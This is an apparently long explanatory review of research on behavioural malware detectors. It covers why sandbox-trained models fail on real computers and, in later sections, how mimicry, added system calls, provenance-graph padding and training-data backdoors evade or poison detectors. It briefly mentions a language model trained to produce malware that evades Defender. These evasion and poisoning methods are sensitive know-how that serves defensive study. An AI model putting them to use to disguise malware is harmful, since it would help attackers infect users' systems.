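The endpoint traces came from an antivirus company whose product recorded programs on Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. Users had opened these programs themselves, and the product's earlier checks had failed to classify them. The collection contains about 1 million traces of 26,000 programs, of which about 900 were malicious. Kaya and colleagues looked up the programs on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and labelled a program as malware if more than five engines flagged it.

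The researchers also needed sandbox traces from the same period. They collected existing reports from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American, because malware often stops working once its authors' servers shut down, so running the old programs again would not have worked. The reports covered about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs. The researchers converted all the traces to one format, trained on programs first seen before 1 April 2018 and tested on later ones.

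The simplest of the three models tested did best on endpoints. It counts pairs of neighbouring words in a trace, such as a folder name followed by a file name. Trained on endpoint traces, it caught 49.5% of malware, compared with 42.8% for a transformer based on Nebula.

The 17% figure is optimistic because Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each model and averaged the results of the 20 that did best on the endpoint test set. A company with only sandbox traces would not have the endpoint data to choose its model that way. When the researchers chose versions by results in the training sandbox, endpoint detection was 11.2%. Choosing by results in the other sandbox raised it to 13.9%.

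Detection also falls when a model is trained on endpoint data and tested on sandbox data. On the public leaderboard run by Kaya and colleagues, the endpoint-trained model catches 49.5% of endpoint malware but only 9.0% of malware in one sandbox and 20.9% in the other. Endpoint malware therefore can't simply be a harder version of sandbox malware, because this model would then have done well on the sandbox tests. But it was trained on only about 500 malicious programs, so it may also have lacked examples of many malware families common in the sandboxes.

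### Only the hard cases are left

Earlier checks remove the easy cases before a behavioural detector examines a program. About 24% of the malware in the endpoint test was generic, meaning it did not fit any known family, compared with 5% in the sandbox test.

Kaya and colleagues tested the sandbox-trained model on sandbox traces, but changed the mix of malware families to match the mix on endpoints. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Since the recording environment was the same, the 30-point drop came from the change in malware alone.

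Researchers often make their tests easier still by leaving out borderline programs, which some antivirus engines flag and others do not. A detector on a real computer has to classify these programs too. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as borderline if between 1 and 19 engines flagged it. Such programs made up 27.7% of the endpoint test set, and removing them raised the endpoint-trained model's detection rate from 49.5% to 66.9%.

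The harmless programs at this stage are also hard to classify. Microsoft published 7.8% of the harmless programs in the endpoint test, and nearly all of these were Windows Defender updates, which make sensitive changes to the computer. The endpoint-trained model gave these updates an average score of 37%, about two and a half times its average for harmless programs. The sandbox test set contained only two such updates.

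### The same program on different computers

With the same mix of malware, the sandbox result of 63% was still well above the results on endpoints, partly because programs behave differently on different computers.

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured these differences in 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021). Kaya and colleagues took their endpoint data from this collection, so the two studies are not independent. For each program, Avllazagaj and colleagues measured the spread in the number of actions across the middle half of its traces, so that a few extreme runs would not distort the result. The median spread was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. An average trace contained about 150 actions.

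The Ramnit worm behaves differently on different computers. If it lacks administrator rights on a vulnerable copy of Windows 7, it tries to gain them by a method that creates many mutexes. On other versions of Windows, or if it already has those rights, it skips this step. A detector trained in a Windows 7 sandbox could learn to recognise Ramnit by these mutexes and then miss it on many real computers.

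Malware also changes over time. One program that secretly mined cryptocurrency created up to 14 temporary files on some computers until 18 January 2018, and then stopped creating them. When a harmless program ran again on the same computer weeks later, it usually used the same file names and settings, but malware often did not.

Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend running each malware sample on several machines with different configurations. File names from one computer's trace were enough to recognise an average of 82% of the same program's other runs, and names from three computers raised this to about 90%. Recognising a new run of a known program is much easier than detecting unknown malware, so these figures do not show how well a trained model would do with more varied traces.

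Sandboxes capture little of the variety in how a program behaves on real computers. Kaya and colleagues measured the difference between traces on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean almost nothing in common. For programs from the maker of the Opera browser, the average difference was 0.05 within the Chinese sandbox and 0.69 between endpoints. The launcher for the game platform Roblox may download files for an update or start a game, depending on what the user clicks. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game, so a model trained on those traces would have no example of the program's main use.

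### Clues that exist only in the sandbox

Some sandbox traces contain patterns that indicate malware only in that sandbox. In the Chinese sandbox's training data, 9% of programs interacted with Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, and all of them were malicious. On endpoints, 0.2% of programs did so, and none were malicious.

Kaya and colleagues believe that the sandbox's operator installed the browser to make the machine resemble an ordinary Chinese computer. Viruses that attach themselves to other programs then infected the browser. The music program Spotify produced the same false clue in the American sandbox. The researchers found more than 100 such clues. A network that learns one sandbox's false clues will score well there, but the clues won't help it on other computers.

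Malware that evades sandboxes also makes short traces a misleading sign of malware. According to earlier research cited by Kaya and colleagues, 40% to 80% of malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis. If it detects a sandbox, it may stop before doing any harm, leaving a very short trace. Short sandbox traces therefore come mostly from malware, and the sandbox-trained model learned to give them high scores. On endpoints, short traces are no more likely than others to come from malware. The model caught 15% of malware among endpoint traces with fewer than ten actions, compared with 20% across all endpoint traces.

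Kaya and colleagues then compared nine malware families that left shorter traces in the sandbox than on endpoints, a sign of hiding, with 21 families that did not:

| Malware families | Caught in the sandbox | Caught on endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Probably hiding | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Probably not hiding | 83.0% | 23.3% |

In the sandbox, the malware that tried to hide was easier to catch. The sandbox figures come from about 2,900 programs in each group, but the endpoint figures come from only 49 and 120, so the three-point difference on endpoints could easily be chance. The families may also differ in ways unrelated to hiding.

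### Uncertain labels

A model also learns the mistakes in its training labels. The researchers labelled 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training set as malware because more than five antivirus engines had flagged each one. The model learned to associate Roblox with malware and gave the 29 Roblox programs in the test set an average score of 40%, although none of them was labelled as malware.

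Kaya and colleagues consider the overall effect of wrong labels minimal because the labels they trained on agreed with more recent ones for 97% of endpoint programs. But the training set contained about 17,000 programs, so the other 3% would be about 500, roughly the number of malware programs in the set. If many of those 500 were labelled as malware, they could have greatly affected what the model learned.

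A label that is correct for a program can also be misleading for a particular run. For example, 2.3% of the endpoint traces from the WannaCry ransomware contained no known sign of an attack. The endpoint-trained model gave these traces an average score of 52%, compared with 97% for the other WannaCry traces and 13% for harmless programs.

### Fixes that gained a few points

To make the endpoint-trained model less sensitive to doubtful labels, Kaya and colleagues replaced the labels 0 and 1 with *soft labels*, which can lie anywhere between them:

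label = min[(*d* / 20)^0.75, 1],

where *d* is the number of engines that flagged the program. A program flagged by six engines gets a label of 0.41 instead of 1, so training no longer pushes the model to be certain about it.

Researchers changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox-trained model's training data to match the mix on the endpoints. Using equal numbers of samples from every family made detection slightly worse, probably because there were more than 600 families and some family labels were wrong.

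They then trained both models to give similar embeddings to two traces of the same program from different computers or sandboxes. This method, *invariant learning*, adds a term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss − *α* × average of cos(*e*₁, *e*₂),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the embeddings of the two traces, and *α* sets how much their similarity matters. A model that relies on Sogou Explorer will give the Chinese and American traces of the same virus different embeddings, so the extra term discourages it from using that clue.

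| Training traces | Original model | After changing the labels or family mix | After adding invariant learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 16.7% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| Endpoints | 49.5% | 50.6% | 51.8% |

The endpoint test set contained only about 400 malicious programs, so the rise from 49.5% to 51.8% means about nine more detections. The researchers also used this test set to choose the best value of *α*, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Setting *α* too high could also remove useful information, since some features that depend on the environment help identify malware.

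More endpoint data would probably raise the detection rate further. In a separate experiment, training on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint data gave detection rates of 35%, 41% and 46%, so each doubling added five or six points. If that continued, reaching 95% would take about nine more doublings, or roughly 500 times as much data. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap. But a large antivirus company has far more than 500 malicious programs to train on, so its model may well do better than 49%.

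### Limits of the 2018 data

The endpoint traces are eight years old, cover about six months and come from customers of a single company. Kaya and colleagues argue that the age of the traces matters little because the study is about the gap between sandboxes and endpoints, not particular threats. This is reasonable for causes of the gap such as user clicks and installed programs, which still differ between sandboxes and real computers, but the exact percentages could be quite different for current malware.

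The way the company collected the traces may also make detectors look worse than they are. Its product stopped programs that it recognised as malicious while they were running, and Avllazagaj and colleagues kept only programs that had ended normally. The collection therefore leaves out malware that the company's behavioural checks caught. A detector tested on all the malware that the static checks had missed would probably catch a larger share.

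The tests also favoured the detectors by letting them analyse each trace after the program had finished, so Kaya and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for early detection. Many products need a false-positive rate far below 1%, which would lower the detection rate further.

### Concept drift and the order of time

Researchers can miss concept drift, the gradual change in malware after training, if they split a collection of programs into training and test sets at random, because some training programs will then be newer than some test programs. A detector might learn from a 2018 version of a malware family and then get credit for recognising the 2016 version, although a real product in 2016 could not have trained on the 2018 version.

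Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, call this error *temporal bias*. They argue that it helped produce F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors, which made the problem look almost solved. They built a testing framework that keeps the data in a realistic time order and used it to evaluate three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

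The framework also corrects *spatial bias*, which occurs when the test data do not represent what a detector would encounter in use, for example because they contain too much malware. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs. Its F1 score is 0.97 if half the test programs are malicious, 0.93 if one in ten is, and only 0.65 if one in 100 is. The error rates are the same in all three tests, so the drop in F1 comes entirely from the smaller share of malware.

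*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports that detectors may not perform consistently over time even after retraining on newer programs, the usual response to drift.

Drift can explain little of the drop in accuracy that Kaya and colleagues measured, because their test period began immediately after their training period. Drift also affects mainly malware, but in their data harmless programs looked unfamiliar too. A filter set to reject the most unusual 10% of sandbox traces rejected 53% of malicious endpoint traces and 39% of harmless ones. Regular retraining on the latest sandbox traces would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

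### Shortcuts in other malware tests

Static detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar data. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports that researchers at the Polytechnic of Porto tested Windows detectors on datasets not used to train them. Malware that reaches companies comes from different sources than the training data, and its writers have often disguised its code. Static detectors do not use a program's behaviour in a sandbox, so differences in behaviour cannot be the only reason accuracy falls outside the laboratory.

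Some models do well in laboratory tests by using clues that have little to do with what a program does. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) built an Android malware detector that uses only package names, the identifiers developers give their apps. It performed about as well as leading detectors under the same conditions, and sometimes better. A malware author can choose a new package name without changing what the app does.

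Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* that researchers often overvalue complex models in malware tests. One of the simple models they used for comparison decides from a single feature. If one feature is enough to do well, the test can't show whether a deep network has learned anything more useful.

### Provenance detectors under stricter tests

Researchers have reported near-perfect results for detectors that analyse provenance graphs. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight of these detectors in a common framework and concluded that they were not ready for practical use.

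One reason is that some earlier researchers counted false alarms as correct detections. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains that some labelled everything within two steps of an attack node as malicious. If a malicious program read a common system file, a detector could get credit for flagging that file or another harmless program that used it. Others labelled whole batches of events as malicious if an attack occurred among them. Bilot and Pasquier's team checked the attack records from DARPA's tests by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each dataset, where earlier researchers had labelled thousands.

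Some systems used test data in training, and many gave very different results when run again with the same settings. Researchers often tuned their own detector carefully but did not tune the detectors they compared it with.

The team then built Velox, a much simpler detector that does not use a graph network. For each event, it takes the text describing the two things involved, such as a program's command line and a file's path, and predicts which system call connects them. Like Kairos, it treats a large prediction error as a sign of an unusual event. Bilot and colleagues report that this small network matched or beat the best existing systems on five of seven DARPA datasets and ran faster.

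The team that developed Velox produced these results, using a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. Orthrus, an earlier detector from the same team, was the only other system to find all the attacks with high precision. But at its default threshold, Orthrus found only 1 of 44 malicious items in the test by Xiao and colleagues described earlier. The Velox team argues that a low count is less serious than it looks because finding one node of an attack is enough to alert an analyst.

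Velox's success may also mean that the DARPA tests are too easy. Bilot and Pasquier cite research showing that the tests' normal activity is partly artificial and their attacks are unusually conspicuous. An office computer has more varied harmless activity, and a careful intruder would try to blend in with it.

### Why product tests report 99%

Testers of commercial antivirus products routinely report detection rates above 99%, with very few false alarms. These results are compatible with the much lower figures that Kaya and colleagues found, because they tested only the behavioural stage. Product tests cover the entire product and use a broad collection of malware, most of which signatures and static models can stop before it runs.

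If the earlier stages stop a share *s* of malware and the behavioural stage catches a share *b* of the rest, the whole product catches

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Kaya and colleagues give the example of a product whose static checks stop 95% of malware and whose behavioural stage catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. The table uses the same calculation with their measured rates of 17% and 49%.

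| Malware stopped before it runs | Total if the behavioural stage catches 17% | Total if it catches 49% | Total if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 98% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

If a product's static checks are good enough, its overall detection rate hardly depends on the behavioural stage. The product can therefore detect 99% of malware even if that stage misses more than half of the malware it checks.

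Kaya and colleagues could not test a whole product this way because they found the original files for fewer than 10% of the endpoint programs and could not run static checks on the rest. They recommend that researchers collect both files and traces so they can measure how many infections each stage prevents.

Which figure matters more to a user depends on the threat. The 99% rate is a reasonable guide to protection against malware like that in the test collection. It is a poor guide to protection against a new program whose author has already checked that it passes the static stages, because only the behavioural stage can stop that program.

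## Changing a program's recorded behaviour to avoid detection

Malware that passes the static checks must still get past the behavioural detector. Its author can't remove the actions that give it away, because it needs them to steal passwords or encrypt files, so most attacks add harmless actions around the harmful ones. Researchers have fooled some detectors every time this way, but they often edited a recorded trace or graph without running a modified program to check whether it would produce that record.

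### Actions instead of pixels

An attacker can set each pixel in a digital photograph to any value the attack requires, but a malware author can change the model's input numbers only by changing what the program does. To change one number, the author must find an action that affects it, and that action may change other numbers too.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on attacks of this kind:

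| Constraint | What it means for a malicious program |
|---|---|
| Available changes | The author must be able to make the change, for example by adding an action |
| Preserved function | The program must still do its harmful work |
| Plausibility | The program must look genuine to a person who inspects it |
| Robustness to cleaning | The change must survive software that removes pointless code or actions before the model scores the rest |

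Suppose a detector turns a program *z* into the numbers *x* = *φ*(*z*), and a calculation shows that adding *δ* to those numbers would fool the model. The author makes a set of changes *T* to the program, and the detector then calculates

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*.

The extra term *η* stands for *side-effect features*, which are unwanted changes that the program's author could not avoid. For example, a program might score 0.90 against a threshold of 0.50, and the calculation might show that one extra network request would lower the score to 0.40. But the program may have to load a network library to make the request, and loading it could raise the score to 0.55. The author usually can't calculate side effects in advance and has to build the program to measure them. A success rate based only on calculated scores may therefore be higher than the rate for real programs.

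Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, a static detector of Android malware that adds up a weight for each feature it finds in an app. They had full knowledge of the detector and copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Every app that their software built without an error passed as harmless. The same was true of a hardened version of DREBIN, although they had to add more features.

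The added code was designed never to run, so that the malware would still work. This works against a static detector, but a behavioural detector would have recorded the same trace as before. To fool a behavioural detector, the program has to carry out the added harmless actions.

### Mimicry

The basic detection method is older than deep learning. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, describe an early detector by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues that divided a program's system calls into short overlapping windows of, for example, six calls. It learned which windows occurred in normal use and raised an alarm when it found one it had not seen before.

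In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an intruder could defeat such a detector with a *mimicry attack*, which makes harmful activity look like a harmless program's. One way is to add calls that have no effect until every window looks normal. In this invented example, the detector uses windows of three calls:

| Program | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | open, read, close, open, write, close | No alarm |
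| Attack | open, read, write, close | Alarm, because "open, read, write" is new |
| Disguised attack | open, read, **close, open**, write, close | No alarm, because every window is familiar |

The detector records the names of the calls but not which files they involve, so the two added calls can involve a file unrelated to the attack.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, list two other forms of mimicry. An attacker can keep a harmless sequence of calls and change only their arguments, such as file names, or can use different calls that achieve the same result. Rosenberg and colleagues chose instead to add calls that do nothing, because these methods were not flexible enough to disguise every program.

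A neural network can recognise malware without an exact match to a window it has learned, but an attacker can still affect its score by adding calls. An added call can lower the score directly or separate two calls that look suspicious together. A limit on input length is another weakness. Nebula, the transformer described earlier, uses only the first 512 tokens of a trace, so a program that began with enough harmless actions could push the harmful ones out of the model's input.

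### Adding calls to a sequence

Rosenberg and colleagues could not obtain a commercial detector based on call sequences, so they built 14 of their own, including recurrent networks and simpler models. They trained and tested them on sandbox traces from about 400,000 programs. The detectors examined windows of 140 calls and flagged a program if any window looked malicious, so the attacker had to disguise every suspicious window.

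In one experiment, the attacker knew which calls the detector recorded but not how it worked. The attacker submitted call sequences to the detector, used its classifications to train a substitute model on 2,240 examples, and then used the substitute's gradient to choose which calls to add. The modified sequences evaded the neural networks in 93% to 100% of cases and three simpler models in about 70%.

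The three simpler models were not necessarily more robust than the neural networks. Rosenberg and colleagues think the substitute, a recurrent network, resembled the simpler models less, so an attacker with a better substitute might do as well against them. The simpler models were also less accurate before the attack, at 86% to 91%, compared with at least 94% for the neural networks.

Adding randomly chosen calls fooled one of the networks in 50% of cases, compared with 96% for calls chosen using the gradient. Much of the weakness therefore came from the detector's sensitivity to any extra calls.

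It is less clear how many calls the attacker had to add. The paper reports between 0.0005% and 0.0049% of the original number, but in a trace of average length, about 100,000 calls, the lower figure would be half a call. The numbers are probably fractions, not percentages, in which case the attacker added roughly 50 to 490 calls to a trace of average length.

Rosenberg and colleagues also built software that makes a program carry out the added calls. They compared 18,000 programs before and after modification, and all of them still made the original calls in the same order with the same results. But they describe running the detector on the modified program's newly recorded calls for only one program, the WannaCry ransomware. The modified WannaCry still encrypted files, and the detector classified it as harmless. The high success rates for the other programs come from edited call sequences.

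The same group later reduced the number of queries the attacker needs. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) reports a success rate of about 98% when the attacker can see the detector's score and 88% when the attacker can see only its verdict, so hiding the score gave little protection.

### Running the modified malware again

A program rarely produces the same trace twice. The timing of its tasks, the state of the network and other running programs can change the order of its calls. An added call that hides a suspicious pattern in one run may therefore appear in the wrong place in the next.

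*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) counted an attack as successful only if the modified program, when run again, fooled the detector. It tried two ways of allowing for differences between runs: starting from the longest trace recorded for each program, and looking for additions that worked on several traces at once.

They first repeated the easier test on edited sequences. With full access to a recent detector, their method succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases. For programs in one collection, it added an average of 27 calls, compared with 202 for the earlier method by Rosenberg and colleagues.

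Results varied much more when they ran the modified programs in a sandbox:

| Attacker's knowledge | Additions based on the longest trace | Additions based on several traces |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the detector | 57% to 99% | 65% to 91% |
| No access, so the attacker used another detector as a substitute | 47% to 51% | 49% to 63% |

The 99% success rate comes from only 73 runs, on programs that had few kinds of harmless call available and needed few calls added. Across all the programs in the broadest test, the same method succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs. Using several traces usually gave better results, which supports the view that differences between runs were a large part of the problem.

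The figures for an attacker without access need more caution. The target's developers recommended a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the detector failed to identify the original malware properly at that setting. Digregorio and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate was between 10% and 32.5%, far too high for a product. At a practical threshold, the detector might have missed much of this malware even if its recorded behaviour had not been changed.

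The modified programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases. The true figure may be higher, because some of the apparent damage could have been ordinary variation between runs. All the tests ran in a Windows 7 sandbox against two research models, so they do not show how often the method would work against a commercial product on a user's computer.

### Hiding in a provenance graph

A provenance graph connects each action to the process that caused it, so harmless actions added by an attacker still lead back to the break-in. This should make mimicry harder, but Goyal and colleagues found that detectors lose much of this history when they reduce a graph to a short list of numbers.

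Many detectors divide the graph into *neighbourhoods*, each consisting of one node and the nodes within a few steps of it. Unicorn, for example, uses neighbourhoods of at most three steps. If an attacker starts harmless activity four steps from the break-in, its neighbourhood looks the same as it would if the computer's owner had started it.

The detector then combines the neighbourhoods into a summary of the whole graph. Suppose an attack creates 300 unusual neighbourhoods in a graph of 3,000, which is 10% of the total. If the attacker adds 27,000 ordinary ones in their usual proportions, the unusual share falls to 1%, and the attack hardly affects the summary even though all 300 unusual neighbourhoods are still in the graph.

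ProvDetector, another system, tries to avoid this by keeping only the 20 rarest paths through the graph. It raises an alarm if at least three of them differ too much from paths it has learned. An attacker can repeat a path that is rare but familiar from training. The copies take up most or all of the 20 places, so the attack's own paths are no longer among those checked.

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors and evaded every one in 100% of cases. The table shows how many events they had to add to fool the three they studied most closely:

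| Detector | 100 recordings of one browser attack | One attack from DARPA's tests |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 40,000 to 300,000, depending on the method | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 80,000 extra events would be hard to notice by volume alone, because they amounted to about 1.6% of the normal activity in the DARPA graph. But the 100% success rate comes from tests with little variety in the attacks. The browser test used 100 recordings of the same attack, and the DARPA test used a single attack. The researchers also had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions and design a third themselves, so the original versions might have behaved differently.

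The attacker did not need to know every setting. When Goyal and colleagues changed an important setting in each of the three detectors, the same edited graphs still fooled StreamSpot and Unicorn every time and ProvDetector at least 86% of the time. A combination of methods also fooled all three detectors at once, but it failed when the methods were applied in the wrong order.

These results come from edited graphs, but the researchers also carried out a live attack on a virtual machine. After breaking in through the Firefox browser, the attacker visited ordinary websites before stealing data. With access to the system's logs, the attacker evaded all three detectors. Without the logs, the attacker had to guess which sites the victim usually visited. This still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn, but only partly succeeded against ProvDetector. The attack shows that mimicry can work on a running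 system, but one scenario isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

Goyal and colleagues left the attack's own steps unchanged. ProvNinja, the method in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (2023), instead looks for less conspicuous steps. *Marlin* (2024) describes ProvNinja's main idea as a chain of "gadgets", or small pieces of ordinary activity.

Suppose program A almost never starts program C, but A often starts B, and B often starts C. If a detector gives the direct step from A to C a probability of 0.1%, the error for that step, measured as −log *p*, is 6.9. If the steps from A to B and from B to C have probabilities of 20% and 30%, their errors are 1.6 and 1.2. A detector that scores each step separately would not flag the route through B as unusual. Detecting it would require analysing the whole chain and what started it.

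### Tests of newer graph detectors

Developers have since designed detectors, including *MirGuard* (2025), to resist this kind of manipulation. Many newer systems also score individual nodes instead of the whole graph, so harmless activity elsewhere should do less to hide a malicious process. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban argue that attacks based only on how often events occur are less effective against detectors that also consider the order and meaning of events.

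Two tests from 2026 support this view, but both have limits. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that adding 1,000 to 5,000 events with the method of Goyal and colleagues lowered a new detector's score only modestly and did not hide the attack. However, Goyal and colleagues needed at least 9,000 additions to fool the older detectors, so a larger attack might have lowered the score further.

*ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection on a DARPA dataset altered with the software that Goyal and colleagues released. ProvAgent learns how each kind of program normally behaves, so a program looks more suspicious if it performs harmless actions that belong to a different kind of program. But the attack was designed for older detectors. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent would try to choose actions that suited the program, as the live attacker did by using a browser to visit websites.

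*SoK* (2026), a survey from October, concludes that neither learned detectors nor hand-written rules were inherently robust in the tests it reviewed. Small changes to commands evaded many publicly available rules, so replacing a neural network with rules would not remove the problem. An attacker with enough control over a computer can also stop the sensor or falsify its records, leaving even a perfect model with missing or false data.

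### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a popular computer game to malicious files made the static machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus product classify most of them as harmless. It said the method worked on close to 90% of the 384 malicious files it tested. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and released a fix.

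The model had given the game's text so much weight that it cancelled out the signs of malware. If a file's malicious features added 6 points to its score and the text subtracted 9, the total would be −3, and a model with a threshold of 0 would classify the file as harmless. A behavioural model that treats some actions as evidence of harmlessness has the same weakness. Kaspersky's design, in which the suspicion score can never fall, is meant to prevent this.

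In the Cylance case, Skylight Cyber had its own copy of the product, so the company could study the product and test files without alerting anyone. Once it had found suitable text, adding that same text worked on many unrelated programs.

The success rate of adding text to the end of a file doesn't carry over to behavioural detectors. The text doesn't have to do anything and is the same on every computer, whereas added actions take time, may interfere with the program and can appear in a different order at each run. The detector may also stop the program before the harmless actions are finished.

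### Whether real attackers need these methods

Many malware authors may not need to calculate which actions to add to evade a detector. The malicious programs that Kaya and colleagues studied on users' computers had already got past a security company's defences. Even the researchers' improved detectors caught only about 22% of them when trained on sandbox data and 52% when trained on endpoint data, although nobody had altered the programs to fool these particular detectors.

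Static models have a similar problem. *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) reports that they catch more than 94% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but do much worse on malware that antivirus products initially missed. The survey gives the drop as "55-65%", which could mean to that level or by that amount. Either way, the models miss many real malware samples that researchers have not altered.

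This evidence doesn't show how the malware avoided detection. Some malware writers may have tested their programs against security products and changed them until the products no longer detected them. That would also be evasion, even without a gradient or a substitute model, and the finished program might contain no sign of it. Goyal and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes disguising malicious activity as legitimate among the techniques that real intruders use.

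Calculated attacks could also become easier to carry out. Rosenberg and colleagues note that their software doesn't need a program's source code, so people who buy malware could use it, not just those who write it. Language models may also help attackers. In 2025, the security company Outflank reported that a model it had trained could produce programs that evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time.

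Still, researchers altered the programs and graphs in all the experiments on behavioural detectors described above. The results show what an attacker could do, but not that criminals already calculate their additions this way.

The usefulness of such a method also depends on the attacker's aim. When the attacker had no access to the detector, the modified programs that Digregorio and colleagues tested escaped detection in roughly half of their runs. That could be enough for a criminal trying to infect thousands of unrelated computers. But an intruder who had to run the program on ten computers in one company would avoid detection on all of them only about once in 1,000 attempts, assuming an independent 50% chance of detection on each.

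## Poisoned training data, false alarms and faulty updates

An attacker can try to poison the next version of a malware detector by supplying some of the files that a security company uses to retrain it, instead of disguising malware to fool the current version.

### Where the training files come from

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, write that a satisfactory detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that companies write for their own use and many versions of popular ones. Security companies therefore often get files from platforms where anyone can submit them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, write that antivirus companies also collect files from their customers' computers and from honeypots,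 decoy machines meant to attract attacks.

People can't label this many files by hand, so the platforms run each file through a pool of antivirus engines, and whoever builds the training set decides how many engines must flag a file before it counts as malware. The threshold was more than five engines in the work by Kaya and colleagues, and at least 40 in EMBER, a public collection of data on 1.1 million Windows files. With a low threshold, a few false detections can get a harmless program labelled as malware, while a high one leaves out malware that most engines miss, which is the kind a new detector most needs to learn.

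An attacker can add files to a company's training data without breaking into its systems. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014) that anyone can submit a file to a public analysis service such as VirusTotal, from which registered users collect malware. Severi and colleagues consider it very expensive for a company to inspect every file it receives, because there are so many and the work requires skill. If the company runs the files in a sandbox to record their behaviour, some of the recorded traces will come from the attacker's files.

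### Merging families of malware

Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning on behavioural data by attacking Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware with similar sandbox traces. Analysts use such groups to recognise new families and write signatures for them.

The attacked version of Malheur merges two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. Suppose it merges groups less than 0.5 apart, and two families are 0.8 apart. A new sample halfway between them is 0.4 from each, so Malheur will combine all three into one group. An attacker can move a sample towards another family by adding actions to it, which leaves its original actions intact.

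In a test on about 1,600 malware samples collected up to 2009, adding about 30 poisoned samples (2% of the data) reduced the number of groups from 40 to five. At 5%, only one group remained. Samples with randomly chosen additions had almost no effect.

The attack worked less well on 657 samples from five families that were common in 2013. It damaged the grouping but could not merge all the groups, perhaps because the samples' traces (lists of recorded actions) contained fewer kinds of action for an attacker to add. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the data and settings, and they edited the traces instead of building and running new malware. Malheur sorts programs already known to be malicious, so the result doesn't show how much malware a poisoned detector would miss.

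### A pattern that the detector learns to trust

Severi and colleagues studied a *backdoor*, a form of poisoning that teaches a detector to treat a particular pattern, the *trigger*, as a sign of harmlessness. If *F* is a detector trained on clean data and *F′* is the poisoned one, the attacker wants

*F′*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary file *x*,

but *F′*(*x* + trigger) = harmless when *x* is malware.

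The attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs, which the antivirus engines correctly label harmless. Researchers call this a *clean-label* attack because it needs no false labels. After training on these files, the detector associates the trigger with harmless software, so malware containing the trigger may go undetected.

The main experiments used static features of Windows files from the EMBER dataset. Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the 600,000 training files (6,000), changing only eight of each file's 2,351 features. The detector, a model built from decision trees, then missed more than 97% of the marked malware, all of which it had recognised before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

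That attacker could change any feature and knew the model and its training data. In practice, a change must leave the program working, and the researchers' software could safely alter only 17 features. The table shows how much this and other limits weakened the attack on the same type of model.

| Attacker | Share of training files poisoned | Marked malware that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
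| Can change any feature and knows the model | 1% | More than 97% |
| Can change 17 features and can only query the model | 1% | About 55% |
| Can change 17 features, has a substitute model and a fifth of the training data | 1% | About 11% |
| Same as the previous row | 4% | About 40% |

An attacker who wanted to poison even 1% of a commercial training set of 100 million files would have to submit a million files, which would probably attract attention.

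### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

A backdoor that works for any malware also leaves a large trace in the model. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports a test of MNTD, a method that learns to tell poisoned models from clean ones, on models poisoned using the attack by Severi and colleagues. Given one poisoned model and one clean one, MNTD would rate the poisoned model as more suspicious about 92% of the time.

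The *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack is designed to be harder to find. A malware author gains little by protecting other people's malware, so the trigger works only together with features that the author's own programs already share. The detector should still catch other authors' malware that contains the trigger.

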